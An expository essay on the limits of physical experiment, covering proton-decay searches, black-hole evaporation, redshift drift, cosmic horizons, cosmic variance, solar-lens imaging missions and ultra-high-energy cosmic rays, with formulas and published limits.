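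With two extra dimensions a fraction of a millimetre across, M could be as low as 1 TeV. The LHC would then be a Planck-energy collider. For this case, Giddings and Thomas estimated that the LHC might make about one black hole every second.

No one has detected a black hole made by the LHC. In 2018 CMS, one of the LHC's two largest experiments, ruled out black holes with masses up to about 10 TeV in the models that it tested. ATLAS, the other, looked for collisions in which energy seemed to vanish into extra dimensions. In 2021 it reported that M must be above about 11 TeV if there are two extra dimensions, and above about 6 TeV if there are six.

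These results rule out the most hopeful versions of the idea but barely constrain the rest. The LHC data would look the same whether M were 50 TeV or 10^10 TeV. M could still be anywhere from about 10 TeV to 10^16 TeV, and theorists favour the high end largely for the reasons that Jacobs questions. A 100 TeV proton ring or a large muon collider would explore about one of those fifteen powers of ten.

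## How long some experiments would have to wait

Theories that unify the forces usually predict new particles with masses of around 10^16 GeV, about 700 billion times the LHC's collision energy, so no collider will make one. But most of these theories also predict that the new particles occasionally cause a proton to decay, which physicists can look for by monitoring a large tank of water for long enough.

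How long an experiment takes depends on the process it studies. Protons decay at random, if they decay at all, so someone who watches ten times as many can expect to see a decay ten times sooner. Black holes evaporate gradually, so watching more of them doesn't make any of them evaporate sooner.

### Proton decay

In the Standard Model, protons are stable for all practical purposes, but no fundamental symmetry of the theory guarantees this. Grand unified theories, which unify every force except gravity, add heavy particles such as the X boson. These particles can turn quarks into leptons, the family that includes the electron. In many of these theories, a proton most often decays into a positron (the electron's antiparticle) and a neutral pion, which almost immediately becomes two gamma rays.

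A proton has far too little energy to make an X boson, so the boson can take part only as a brief quantum fluctuation, and heavier bosons make the decay much rarer. *Searches for Baryon Number Violation in Neutrino Experiments* (2022), a survey of the field, gives the proton's lifetime as roughly

τ ≈ 16π²M⁴/(g⁴m⁵)

where M is the mass of the X boson, m is the mass of the proton, g is the strength of the unified force, and ħ and c are 1. Because of the fourth power, a search that reaches ten times the lifetime reaches only 1.8 times the mass.

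The number of decays that an experiment should detect is

expected events = protons × efficiency × time / lifetime

where the efficiency is the fraction of decays that physicists can recognise. Super-Kamiokande, a tank 1,000 metres under a mountain in Japan, holds 50 kilotonnes of water. Physicists originally used the inner 22.5 kilotonnes for this search. A water molecule contains ten protons, so that volume holds about 7.5 × 10^33. If the lifetime were 10^34 years, 0.75 of them would decay each year. The efficiency is about 40%, so the experiment would detect one decay every three years or so.

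More than 11,000 light sensors line the inner tank. A fast charged particle in water gives off a cone of light, which reaches the wall as a ring. A proton decaying into a positron and a pion should produce two or three rings, with energies that add up to the proton's mass and momenta that nearly cancel. Most of the missed decays would be inside oxygen nuclei, where the pion often fails to get out intact. For the two protons in each water molecule that are hydrogen nuclei, the detector would identify 87% of such decays.

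Takenaka, Abe and colleagues (2020), in *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0 and p → μ+π0*, analysed 22 years of data using an enlarged usable volume of 27.2 kilotonnes. The total exposure, mass multiplied by time, was 450 kilotonne-years. They found no candidates for the decay into a positron and a pion. When the expected number of events is 2.3, the chance of seeing none is 10%, so an empty result excludes, at 90% confidence, any lifetime short enough to produce more than 2.3 expected events. The exposure equals 1.5 × 10^35 proton-years. Multiplying by the average detection efficiency of about 37% and dividing by 2.3 gives the published limit of 2.4 × 10^34 years, which was still the standard limit for this decay in 2026. This limit implies an X boson mass above about 5 × 10^15 GeV, although the exact figure depends on the theory. With the reference values in *Probing the Supersymmetric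 Grand Unified Theories with Anomaly Mediation* (2026), the same lifetime corresponds to 7 × 10^15 GeV.

Limits are weaker for proton decays that are harder to recognise. For decay into a neutrino and a kaon, which supersymmetric theories favour, the limit is 6.6 × 10^33 years. The newest result, in *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton* (2026), is a limit of 1.7 × 10^33 years for decay into a positron and an unknown invisible particle.

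In 1960, an experiment in a Swiss railway tunnel set a lower limit of 3 × 10^26 years on the proton's lifetime, and the best limit is now 80 million times longer. The universe is only 1.4 × 10^10 years old, so almost all of the improvement came from watching more protons with less background, rather than from watching for longer.

### What the theories predict

The simplest grand unified theory, which Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed in 1974, predicted a proton lifetime of 10^28 to 10^32 years, and early experiments ruled it out. Supersymmetric versions, which give every known particle a heavier partner, predict a lifetime of about 10^35 years for decays through the X boson. SO(10) theories, another large family, allow 10^28 to 10^40 years. One prediction in *On Baryon and Lepton Number Violation* (2022) is 2 × 10^36 years, which is longer than the next generation of experiments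 can detect.

These predictions are imprecise because nobody knows the exact masses of the heavy particles or how strongly they act on each kind of quark, and corrections from gravity may matter so close to the Planck energy. Some models predict essentially no decay, as *The 2010 Interim Report of the Long-Baseline Neutrino Experiment Collaboration* (2011) warned when it assessed the case for a new detector.

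A few clear decays would be very strong evidence against the Standard Model, which predicts practically none. Physicists learn much less from finding none, because that result excludes particular theories but leaves unification itself possible.

### A larger tank

Hyper-Kamiokande, under construction eight kilometres from Super-Kamiokande, will have 187 kilotonnes of usable water. If the proton's lifetime is just above the present limit, about one detectable decay should occur in that water each year. Lagoda, in *Status, plans, and physics potential of the Hyper-Kamiokande experiment*, reports that workers finished digging the cavern in July 2025 and that the collaboration plans to fill the tank in 2027 and take data from 2028. The expected limit on the proton's lifetime is about 6 × 10^34 years after a decade of data and 10^35 after two. The *Hyper-Kamiokande Design Report* (2018) projected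 a slightly higher limit of 7.8 × 10^34 years after the first decade.

Another detector, DUNE, will use liquid argon, in which kaons are easier to see. According to Fermilab's *Construction begins on massive underground neutrino experiment* (2026), crews in South Dakota were assembling the steel frames of the detector's modules in November.

Atmospheric neutrinos limit how much a still larger tank would help. These neutrinos, which cosmic rays produce in the air, pass through any thickness of rock. Occasionally one hits a nucleus in the water and produces an electron and a pion, which together look like a decaying proton. To measure how often this happens, physicists in Japan fired a neutrino beam from an accelerator into a one-kilotonne tank. *Experimental study of the atmospheric neutrino backgrounds for proton decay* (2008) reports 24 such imitations, equivalent to about 1.6 a year in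 a megatonne of water. Many of these collisions also release a neutron, and the designers of Hyper-Kamiokande expect to reduce the rate to about 0.7 a year by rejecting events with a neutron.

While the expected background is less than one event, doubling an experiment's exposure doubles the proton lifetime it can reach. Beyond that, the reach grows only as the square root of the exposure, because a signal has to stand out from random fluctuations in the background. Decays and background events both increase in proportion to the exposure, but the fluctuations increase as its square root. *Multi-Megaton Water Cherenkov Detector for a Proton Decay Search* calculated that ten years with one megatonne of water would reach a lifetime of 10^35 years, and that ten megatonnes would reach 5 × 10^35 years.

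Physicists can reduce the background further by keeping only the events with very low total momentum, most of which come from hydrogen. For these, the *Design Report* estimates 0.06 background events per megatonne-year, with an uncertainty of a third. If the proton's lifetime were 10^36 years, real decays would occur at about the same rate. If it were longer, a tank of any size would fail to meet the usual standard of three standard errors, because the uncertainty in the background would be too large compared with the number of decays. Better measurements of neutrino collisions would raise this limit.

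For a lifetime of 10^40 years, detecting one decay a year by this method would take about 160 cubic kilometres of water, nearly twice the volume of Lake Geneva. The detector would also record almost 10,000 background events a year.

A longer exposure can also make up for a smaller mass. Some minerals keep microscopic tracks of charged particles for as long as they exist, so a small piece of old rock can hold the record of a very long exposure. *The Final Frontier for Proton Decay* (2024) notes that 100 grams of billion-year-old olivine has the same exposure as 100 kilotonnes of water monitored for a year. On Earth, tracks due to atmospheric neutrinos would hide the signal. The Moon has no atmosphere, and its rock stops most of the particles that would otherwise decay into neutrinos. A sample from deep below the lunar surface should contain, on average, only about half a background track of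 the relevant kind, and could test proton lifetimes of more than 10^34 years for the decay into a kaon. The test would require drilling for the sample on the Moon and then finding a single track in it.

Experiments cannot yet detect proton decay if the proton's lifetime is 10^35 years, but Hyper-Kamiokande should pass that sensitivity in the late 2040s. Reaching 10^36 years would take a much bigger detector or a better idea, but is not obviously beyond this civilisation. No known law forbids a search at 10^40 years, so the limit there is one of resources, but nobody has a plausible way to remove the background events.

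### Black holes and the expanding universe

According to Hawking's calculation, a black hole of mass M has a temperature of ħc³/(8πGMk), where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. For the mass of the Sun, this is 6 × 10^-8 degrees above absolute zero. The time it takes to evaporate in empty space is about

t = 5120πG²M³/(ħc⁴)

or 2 × 10^67 years for one solar mass. The black holes that dying stars leave behind usually have at least three times that mass. Since the time grows as the cube of the mass, they need more than 5 × 10^68 years.

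No stellar black hole has started to shrink. The cosmic background radiation, the faint heat left over from the early universe, has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin. This is much warmer than a stellar black hole, so the black hole absorbs far more energy than it emits. If the universe keeps expanding as it does now, the background will take about 300 billion years to become colder than a black hole of one solar mass.

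If Hawking was right, the time a stellar black hole takes to evaporate is a limit in principle on watching it happen, and more money cannot shorten it. This does not rule out other tests of his theory. A black hole with half the mass evaporates in an eighth of the time, so an observer who wants to see the final stage needs a much lighter one. A better instrument might also detect the radiation long before the end, but a black hole of one solar mass emits only 9 × 10^-29 watts, at a temperature about 40 million times lower than that of its surroundings.

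With the expansion of the universe, better instruments have already made an enormous difference. Expansion stretches the light of distant galaxies, and astronomers call the fractional stretching the redshift, z. If the expansion rate changes, the redshift of a single object should drift as astronomers watch it, at a rate of

dz/dt = (1 + z)H₀ − H(z)

where H₀ is the expansion rate now and H(z) is the rate when the light set out. A positive drift means that the expansion has sped up overall since then, and a negative drift means that it has slowed down. Astronomers already infer this history from the brightness of exploding stars and other evidence, but the drift would show it directly, without a model of what drives the expansion.

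The drift in redshift is tiny because the universe changes over billions of years. *Ultra Long-Term Cosmology and Astrophysics* (2022) puts it at about 10^-9 in ten years. Over that time, the apparent speed of an object at a redshift of 3 changes by two or three centimetres per second. When Allan Sandage proposed the measurement in 1962, existing instruments would have needed about ten million years to detect the change, according to *Probing dark energy with redshift-drift* (2012). In 1998 Abraham Loeb judged that advances in technology would make the measurement feasible over the next few decades. *Cosmology and fundamental physics with the ELT-ANDES spectrograph* (2023) estimates that it would take a few thousand hours of observation, spread over 20 to 25 years, with an instrument planned for the Extremely Large Telescope in Chile.

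The wait has therefore fallen by a factor of about 400,000 since 1962, because more light and a steadier instrument let astronomers detect a smaller change. The remaining wait of decades is a present limit, and its length depends on how much telescope time astronomers are willing to give to the measurement.

### The next supernova in our galaxy

When a massive star runs out of fuel, its core collapses and releases most of the energy as neutrinos in about ten seconds. Physicists have detected such a burst only once, in 1987, when Kamiokande, the predecessor of Super-Kamiokande, recorded about a dozen neutrinos from a star that exploded in a small neighbouring galaxy. Physicists had built Kamiokande to look for proton decay, which it never detected.

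Hyper-Kamiokande should record about 70,000 neutrinos from a supernova about 33,000 light-years away, within our galaxy. These would show how the star's collapse unfolds from moment to moment and how neutrinos behave at densities that no laboratory can produce.

*Witnessing History* (2020) quotes the best combined estimate of the rate in our galaxy as 1.63 core-collapse supernovae per century, give or take 0.46, which means an average wait of 61 years. If they occur at random, the chance of at least one in the next 20 years is about 28%, the chance of waiting more than 140 years is about 10%, and a long gap doesn't make the next one more likely. Nobody has seen a supernova in our galaxy with the naked eye since 1604, but dust hides most of them. *Core-Collapse Supernova detections from Einstein Telescope within the Milky Way* (2026) dates the youngest known remnant to between 110 and 180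 years ago.

Watching more stars helps, as watching more protons does, but only up to a point. Telescopes find thousands of supernovae a year in other galaxies, but the number of neutrinos that reach a detector falls with the square of the distance. Hyper-Kamiokande would catch only about a dozen from a supernova in Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. A bigger detector could cover more galaxies and shorten the wait.

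Hyper-Kamiokande should also detect about 70 neutrinos in ten years from all past supernovae combined. These would reveal the neutrinos' average energy without a wait for a nearby explosion, but not how a single collapse unfolds. Learning that requires keeping a detector running for perhaps a century, which is probably only a present limit.

### How long projects take

Building the apparatus often takes longer than collecting the data. Each period below runs from an early formal proposal to the first major result, or to the date planned for it.

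| Project | Proposal | Design and approval | Construction | Data-taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHC | 1984 | 10 years, to 1994 | 16 years, to full physics running in 2010 | 2 years, to the Higgs boson in 2012 |
| LIGO (gravitational waves) | 1972 | 22 years, to 1994 | 8 years, to the first science run in 2002 | 13 years, including a 5-year rebuild, to the first detection in 2015 |
| LISA (gravitational waves, in space) | 1993 | 31 years, to 2024 | 11 years, to a planned launch in 2035 | 4.5 years planned, after a journey and tests |
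| Hyper-Kamiokande | 2011 | 9 years, to 2020 | 8 years, to a planned start in 2028 | 20 years, to a limit of 10^35 years |

Accelerator experts expect a 100 TeV collider to take at least 25 years to give results, and such a wait is not unusual. The LHC took 28 years from proposal to the discovery of the Higgs boson, even though CERN already had the tunnel. LIGO took 43 years from proposal to its first detection of gravitational waves, and LISA will start collecting data at least 42 years after it was proposed.

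Approval was slow for different reasons. LIGO's designers had to learn how to measure a change in length far smaller than a proton. LISA needed a test spacecraft, launched in 2015, and lost its American partner for several years when NASA ran short of money. Hyper-Kamiokande has also been delayed. Its *Letter of Intent* (2011) assumed that data would arrive from 2019 and that the detector would be about three times the size of the one Japan is building. No physical law caused these delays, so they are present limits, although building with concrete and steel and testing spacecraft take some minimum time.

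The LHC collects data on rare, random events, and more collisions per second produce them sooner. LIGO also benefited from observing more space. Its rebuilt detectors could sense merging black holes three to four times as far away, which covered roughly 30 to 60 times the volume, and they detected a merger within days of reaching that sensitivity.

LISA has a stricter minimum observing time. Many of its sources will be pairs of dead stars that circle each other for millions of years and emit gravitational waves at nearly constant frequencies. Unless the signals are very strong, separating two whose frequencies differ by Δf takes an observing time of roughly 1/Δf. A year is enough to separate frequencies about 3 × 10^-8 hertz apart, and a difference ten times smaller takes about ten years. Running ten copies of LISA side by side for a year would make the signals clearer, but it would not match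 the frequency resolution of a ten-year observation.

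## What distance and the expansion of the universe hide

Astronomers who wait longer also see more of space, because light from more distant places has time to arrive. But the expansion of space is speeding up, so light from some places will never reach us.

### Two horizons

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated how far light can travel in the standard model of cosmology. In that model the expansion speeds up because of dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space at a constant density. If a(t) is the scale of the universe at time t compared with today, a ray of light covers a distance of

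∫ c dt / a(t)

measured as distances are now. From the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago, to the present, this comes to 46.4 billion light-years. That is the particle horizon, the present distance of the farthest places from which any signal could have reached us. From now into the infinite future, the integral adds only another 16.5 billion light-years. That is the event horizon. If a star explodes today beyond it, nobody on Earth will ever see the explosion.

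| Region | Radius today, in billions of light-years |
|---|---|
| Places a light-speed traveller could reach and return from | 8.2 |
| Events happening today that will ever be visible from here | 16.5 |
| Places whose light could have reached us by now | 46.4 |
| Places whose light will ever reach us here | 62.9 |
| Places that someone who left Earth today could ever see | 79.4 |

Most of the galaxies we can see are beyond the event horizon, and we see them as they were long ago. If a galaxy is 31 billion light-years away, no telescope on Earth will ever show what happened there more than about 4 billion years after the Big Bang. Each year the gas that formed roughly 25 more galaxies comes into view, and about three galaxies become permanently unreachable.

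The 46.4 billion light-year figure depends on how the universe has expanded so far, which astronomers have measured well. The 16.5 billion figure is a forecast that will be wrong if dark energy changes. In March 2025 the team behind DESI, an instrument in Arizona that is mapping almost 50 million galaxies, reported signs that dark energy is weakening. *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) describes similar evidence from exploding stars. Cosmologists disagree about how to interpret these findings. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) reports that Catherine Heymans of Edinburgh is "very convinced" by the DESI result, while George Efstathiou of Cambridge is confident that the team has misinterpreted it.

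If the acceleration stopped for good and the expansion went on, there would be no event horizon, and light from any galaxy would eventually reach us. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fitted a model in which the expansion can reverse, and found a 93.8% probability that it will, assuming the model is right. If the expansion reversed, the time left before the collapse would limit what anyone could see.

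### One sky to sample

The oldest light telescopes can detect is the cosmic background radiation, which dates from when the universe was about 380,000 years old and first became transparent. Its temperature varies slightly across the sky. In the standard account, these variations began as random fluctuations, so a theory can predict their typical strength but not where the hot and cold spots will be.

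Cosmologists sort the variations by a number ℓ, the multipole. The spots at multipole ℓ are about 180/ℓ degrees across, so the lowest multipoles describe the largest features. Each multipole has 2ℓ+1 independent components. Their strengths are random draws from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a variance of C_ℓ, which is the quantity that a theory predicts. The best estimate of C_ℓ is the average of the squared strengths. The square of one such draw has a variance of 2C_ℓ², so an average over 2ℓ+1 of them has a relative error of

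√(2/(2ℓ+1))

This error is 63% at ℓ = 2, 31% at ℓ = 10, 10% at ℓ = 100 and 3% at ℓ = 1,000. A perfect instrument would have the same error, because there is only one sky to measure. Cosmologists call it cosmic variance.

This limit matters most for the quadrupole, the pattern at ℓ = 2. *Constraints on the remote quadrupole field from the polarized Sunyaev Zel'dovich effect* (Krywonos, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) gives the measured C₂ as 219 and the standard model's prediction as 1,060, both in squared millionths of a degree. The formula for a bell curve implies that about one sky in 25 would have a quadrupole at least this weak by chance, so the gap is not a serious failure of the model. If a rival theory predicted exactly 219, the quadrupole's five components would favour it by a likelihood ratio of only about 7, and a better map of the temperature would not increase that ratio.

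The background has other oddities on large scales, including an unexpected alignment between the patterns at ℓ = 2 and ℓ = 3. Adil, Koutras and Bunn (2024), in *Circumventing Cosmic Variance via Remote Quadrupole Measurements*, note that some of these have probabilities of 1% or less. However, people calculated these odds after noticing the oddities, and any large data set contains some coincidences. The usual remedy is to collect new data, but the existing large-scale temperature map already has very little noise, so measuring it again would add little. This is frustrating because several theories of the early universe, including some that involve quantum gravity, differ from the standard model mainly on these scales.

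Cosmic variance hardly affects questions that depend on smaller features. There are about four million components up to ℓ = 2,000, and together they could determine the overall strength of the variations to about one part in 1,400. Cosmologists can therefore know the amounts of ordinary and dark matter precisely but still be unable to say whether the quadrupole is an accident.

### Adding the third dimension

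The background radiation comes from a thin shell around us, and most of the universe that we can observe is inside that shell. Kamionkowski and Loeb (1997), in *Getting Around Cosmic Variance*, compared the number of independent samples in the shell with the number in the volume inside it. A shell of radius R contains about 4π(R/λ)² regions of size λ, while the volume contains roughly (R/λ)³. A map of the whole volume could therefore reduce the error by a factor of up to about √(R/λ). That factor is ten for structures a hundredth the size of R, but close to one for structures nearly as large as R, where cosmic variance is worst.

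Measurements of smaller variations can still improve greatly. Ma and Scott (2015) estimated in *How much cosmological information can be measured?* that the observable universe contains between 10^13 and 10^15 independent fluctuations that still preserve a record of the initial conditions. Measuring them all would determine the strength of the original variations to roughly one part in ten million. Galaxy surveys have begun this work, and radio telescopes could measure more of the fluctuations by detecting hydrogen gas at a wavelength of 21 centimetres. The main difficulty is that radio emission from our galaxy and from Earth is at least 100,000 times stronger than the signal.

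Ma and Scott's total is a limit in principle. They argue that it also applies to other kinds of measurement, because the expansion rate and the proportion of helium vary slightly from place to place too. The only exception they found would be a laboratory measurement of dark energy, if its density is constant, but nobody knows how to make such a measurement.

Kamionkowski and Loeb also found a way to learn more about the largest features. Electrons in a distant cluster of galaxies scatter some of the background radiation towards us, polarising it to a degree that depends on the quadrupole as seen from the cluster. That quadrupole comes from a different shell, centred on the cluster, so measuring the polarisation from many clusters gives us some of the information that observers stationed across the universe would have.

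The signal from a typical cluster is only about 40 billionths of a degree. Krywonos and colleagues looked for the combined effect of many clusters in existing maps and did not detect it. With the expected signal set to 1, they measured 1.02 with an error of 2.64. They forecast that future data will reduce the error about threefold, making it slightly smaller than the expected signal. A dedicated survey could do better. Adil and colleagues calculated that measuring about 100 clusters well would be enough to strongly test one theory that explains the weak quadrupole. The present evidence for that theory is only about two standard errors.

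### Astronomers who come too late

In *The Return of a Static Universe and the End of Cosmology*, Krauss and Scherrer (2007) concluded that astronomers in a much older universe will be unable to detect any of the main evidence for the Big Bang.

The evidence that the universe is expanding will disappear first. In about 100 billion years (Ord estimates 150 billion), every galaxy outside our small group will have crossed the event horizon. Their last light will stretch to ever longer wavelengths until no one can detect it. The galaxies in our group will have merged into one, surrounded by what looks like empty, unchanging space.

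The expansion will also stretch the background radiation. Once the universe is about 50 times its present age, most of this radiation will have wavelengths of more than 300 kilometres, and the thin gas between the stars will block it from anyone inside the galaxy. The chemical evidence of the Big Bang will also fade. About a quarter of the matter it left was helium, but stars make more, and the proportion could eventually rise to 60%. Stars also destroy deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that is one of the best records of the early universe.

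These astronomers could not infer the missing history from general relativity. The theory requires the universe to expand or contract only if matter is spread evenly through space, but they would see a single island of stars. They could work out that the island had a finite age, but Krauss and Scherrer expected them to believe in a static universe, as most astronomers did in 1900.

Loeb (2011), in *Cosmology with Hypervelocity Stars*, replied that they would still have something to observe. About once every 100,000 years, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy throws out a star fast enough to escape. At a distance r from the merged galaxy, of mass M, such a star has an acceleration of

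−GM/r² + H²r

where H is the expansion rate that dark energy produces by itself. Gravity slows the star at first. Beyond about 7.5 million light-years the second term is larger, and the star speeds up. An astronomer who measured this would know the density of dark energy, and stars closer in would give the mass of the galaxy.

Loeb showed that other numbers can be derived from these two. A galaxy forms with a density of roughly 200 times the average around it, so its density indicates how dense the universe was when it formed. That density is similar to the density of dark energy. Since expansion dilutes matter but not dark energy, matter must have dominated earlier. The ages of the oldest stars would then give the time since the Big Bang.

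The measurement requires about 30 times the precision of the best instruments planned when Loeb wrote, but astronomers would have a trillion years to improve them. Loeb's suggestion that old stars could still reveal the original proportions of the elements is weaker, because the small stars that live that long mix the helium they make into their outer layers. Observing the ejected stars would not restore the map of the background radiation either. Future astronomers might recover the outline of cosmic history, but they would lose most of the detail unless someone had kept records.

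Some evidence is probably already lost to us in the same way. Light from the early history of nearby regions passed the Earth's position billions of years ago, and nothing recorded it. Magnetic monopoles are a more troubling case. Grand unified theories predict that the Big Bang produced these heavy particles, which have a single magnetic pole, but nobody has found one. Alan Guth proposed inflation, a burst of extremely fast expansion in the first moments, partly because it would have spread the monopoles so thinly that there may be none within our horizon. If so, direct evidence for unification once existed and is now out of reach.

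No one can list all the evidence that is missing, because knowing what evidence there should have been requires a theory. But Loeb's reply is a reason to be cautious about declaring a question closed. Krauss and Scherrer went through the kinds of evidence that cosmologists use now, found that each would fail, and called future observers "fundamentally incapable" of learning the truth. Four years later, Loeb proposed another kind of evidence. Some evidence also becomes available only later in the universe's history. Krauss and Scherrer point out that astronomers living when the universe was a tenth of its present age could not have detected dark energy.

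### Other universes and the insides of black holes

Nobody who starts from Earth can see anything more than 79.4 billion light-years from our planet, even by travelling at almost the speed of light. This limit probably prevents us from learning whether space is infinite, because a finite universe a million times wider than our horizon would look the same as an infinite one. *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* explains that we could see everything only if the universe were small enough to wrap round on itself within our view.

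The multiverse raises a harder problem. In many versions of inflation, the fast expansion never ends everywhere at once and keeps producing separate regions, or bubbles, of which our universe is one. If string theory is right, the bubbles might have different particles and forces. *Causal structures in cosmology* (2016) concludes that no observation could reach the other bubbles, unless one of them had collided with ours. A collision could have left a disc-shaped mark on the background radiation. Stephen Feeney and colleagues searched for such marks in 2011 and found no convincing ones, but that is little evidence against bubbles that never touched ours.

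*Special theory of regularity* (2022) takes the strictest view, that no science is possible beyond the observable universe because we have no data from there. That seems too strict. Light from just outside our present horizon will arrive next year, and few people would say that the matter there becomes a scientific subject only then. Physicists also accept unobservable consequences of theories that have passed many other tests. If inflation and string theory had been tested as thoroughly as general relativity, it would be reasonable to believe in the bubble universes they implied.

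The multiverse does not have that kind of support yet. The best argument for it is one that Steven Weinberg made in 1987. He reasoned that if the density of dark energy varies between regions, observers will live only where it is low enough for galaxies to form, and so should expect to measure a value that is small but not zero. In 1998, astronomers discovered dark energy with a density below his limit. But the strength of the argument depends on how common each value is across the multiverse, which nobody can determine. The existence of other bubbles is about as clear an example as there is of a claim that no scientist can check directly.

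Black holes also have a horizon, but an observer can cross it. If general relativity holds at the horizon, no signal from inside can get out, so people outside cannot, even in principle, observe what happens there. A physicist who fell into the black hole at the centre of our galaxy would have about a minute at most to look around before reaching the centre. In the much larger one in the galaxy M87, it would be about 28 hours. The physicist might learn what happens inside but could not report it to anyone outside. Many theorists think that information about whatever fell in eventually leaks out in scrambled form with Hawking radiation, but for a black hole left by a star that would take more than 10^68 years.

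### Seeing and travelling farther

Most distant objects are well inside the horizons, but our telescopes are too small to reveal them. The smallest angle a telescope can resolve is about 1.22 times the wavelength of the light divided by the width of the mirror. In infrared light, a telescope would need a mirror about 90 kilometres across to show an Earth-sized planet 100 light-years away as more than a point. A picture of the planet 1,000 pixels wide would need a mirror 90,000 kilometres across, seven times the diameter of the Earth. A group of smaller telescopes spread over that distance could in theory achieve the same resolution, so this is a limit of resources.

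The Sun could replace the mirror, because its gravity bends light. Light that grazes its edge bends by 1.75 arcseconds, an effect that Eddington's eclipse expedition measured. Rays passing on opposite sides of the Sun therefore meet at a distance equal to the Sun's radius divided by that angle, or about 550 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun). *Direct Multipixel Imaging and Spectroscopy of an Exoplanet* (2018) calculates that the Sun would brighten a distant source about 10^11 times and resolve details 10^-10 arcseconds across. The image of the planet would be about 1.3 kilometres wide, and a spacecraft with an ordinary telescope would move around inside it, recording one pixel at a time.

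Getting there is the main problem. Voyager 1, which travels about 3.6 AU a year, would need roughly 150 years to cover the distance. *A Mission to Nature's Telescope for High-Resolution Imaging of an Exoplanet* (2021) describes spacecraft with solar sails that would pass close to the Sun, then travel at more than 20 AU a year and arrive in about 27 years. Useful pictures may require going farther. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2025) estimates that a spacecraft would have to be at 1,030 AU to show continents on a planet 33 light-years away, and that sharper images could need decades or centuries of observation. Reaching 1,030 AU would take about 50 years at 20 AU a year. Each spacecraft could study only one planetary system, because it would have to move sideways by almost 100 AU to look at a star 10 degrees away in the sky.

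Some measurements require going to the object itself. Physicists have tested general relativity's description of black holes to about 10%, and the space detector LISA should improve that to about 1%. Bambi (2026), in *A Space Mission to Earth's Nearest Black Hole*, proposes sending probes of about a gram that could test it to one part in a million. Lasers would push the probes by their thin sails. Accelerating them to a third of the speed of light in 17 minutes would take at least 15 gigawatts of laser light per gram, the output of about 15 large power stations.

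Nobody knows where the nearest black hole is, because most give off almost no light. Our galaxy's disc should contain about 100 million that formed from dead stars, so one probably lies within about 23 light-years. Probes travelling at a third of the speed of light would take 60 to 75 years to reach a black hole 20 to 25 light-years away, and their results would take another 20 to 25 years to return. The probes would have no way to stop, so they would have to take measurements as they flew past, only just avoiding falling in.

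Bambi sees no fundamental obstacle and thinks the technology could exist in 20 to 30 years. That looks optimistic, since Breakthrough Starshot, the best-known project to build such probes, stopped in September 2025 without launching one. Neither the probe nor its signal can travel faster than light, so if the nearest black hole is 60 light-years away, the results will take at least 120 years from launch, even with better technology.

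## What nature's own high-energy events can reveal

No accelerator is likely to reach the Planck energy, but physicists may not need a high-energy machine to answer a question about high energies. Nature produces high-energy events, and heavy particles can have small effects at low energies.

### Forecasts that failed

In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people might learn the sizes, distances and motions of the stars, but never their chemical composition. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each element emits and absorbs light at its own set of wavelengths, so chemists can identify the elements in a star from its light. Some of the data already existed when Comte wrote. Joseph Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of dark lines in sunlight about twenty years earlier, but nobody knew how to interpret them.

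In 1934 Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a neutrino from radioactive decay could pass through about 10^16 kilometres, or 1,000 light-years, of solid matter. They concluded that there was "no practically possible way of observing the neutrino". Their estimate of how rarely neutrinos interact with matter was about right, but they had not foreseen nuclear reactors. In 1956 Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines put a detector beside a reactor that sent roughly 10^13 neutrinos per second through every square centimetre, and recorded about three an hour.

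Albert Einstein made a similar mistake in 1936. He calculated how the gravity of one star would focus the light of another directly behind it, and saw no hope of observing this because such alignments are so rare. In 1993 astronomers detected the effect by monitoring millions of stars at once.

These cases can make forecasts of impossibility seem less reliable than they are, because people remember failed forecasts better than successful ones. The Paris Academy of Sciences stopped examining perpetual-motion machines in 1775, and nobody has built one since. None of the three discoveries broke a physical law. They used a different signal, a stronger source or more targets. They are a good reason to doubt limits of resources and present limits, but not limits in principle.

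### Cosmic rays

Cosmic rays are particles, mostly atomic nuclei, that reach the Earth from space. Physicists studying them discovered the positron in 1932, the muon in 1936 and the pion in 1947, before accelerators could make muons or pions.

On 27 May 2021 a cosmic ray hit the atmosphere above Utah with an energy of about 2.4 × 10^20 electronvolts. That is about 40 joules, the energy of a tennis ball served at 130 kilometres an hour. *An extremely energetic cosmic ray observed by a surface detector array* (Telescope Array Collaboration, 2023) reports that the shower of particles it produced triggered 23 of the array's 507 detectors, which are spread over 700 square kilometres. If the cosmic ray was a proton hitting a stationary target, the collision energy was about 670 TeV, some 50 times the LHC's. *Where Did the Amaterasu Particle Come From?* (2023) gives a more cautious estimate of the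 cosmic ray's energy, 1.64 × 10^20 electronvolts, which lowers the collision energy to about 555 TeV.

The particle may not have been a proton. An iron nucleus would have shared its energy among 56 protons and neutrons, and each would have collided at only about 90 TeV. Telescopes that detect the faint glow of a shower might have helped identify the particle, but the moonlight was too bright to use them.

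Its origin is also unclear. Particles this energetic lose energy to the cosmic background radiation and typically travel only about 100 million light-years, yet this one came from the direction of a region with very few galaxies. The Telescope Array team suggested that magnetic fields had bent its path, that it came from an unidentified source nearby, or that particle physics is incomplete. Papers listed in *The Global Cosmic Ray Observatory* (2025) explain it as a magnetic monopole, as a product of superheavy dark matter, or as coming from a blazar, a galaxy whose central black hole fires a jet towards us. One particle is not enough to choose between these explanations.

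Detecting more cosmic rays with energies above 10^20 electronvolts would help, but fewer than one per century lands on each square kilometre of Earth. The Telescope Array Collaboration recorded 28 in 13.5 years, while the LHC produces more than a billion collisions per second.

Suppose a new process has a cross-section of 6 × 10^-39 cm², enough for about 1,200 events a year at the LHC's luminosity. Ordinary proton collisions at cosmic-ray energies have a cross-section of about 10^-25 cm², so only one collision in 17 trillion would be of the new kind. At two collisions a year, the average wait would be about 8 trillion years, or about 11 million years if detectors covered the entire Earth. At these energies, cosmic rays can therefore reveal a new process only if it affects a large share of collisions.

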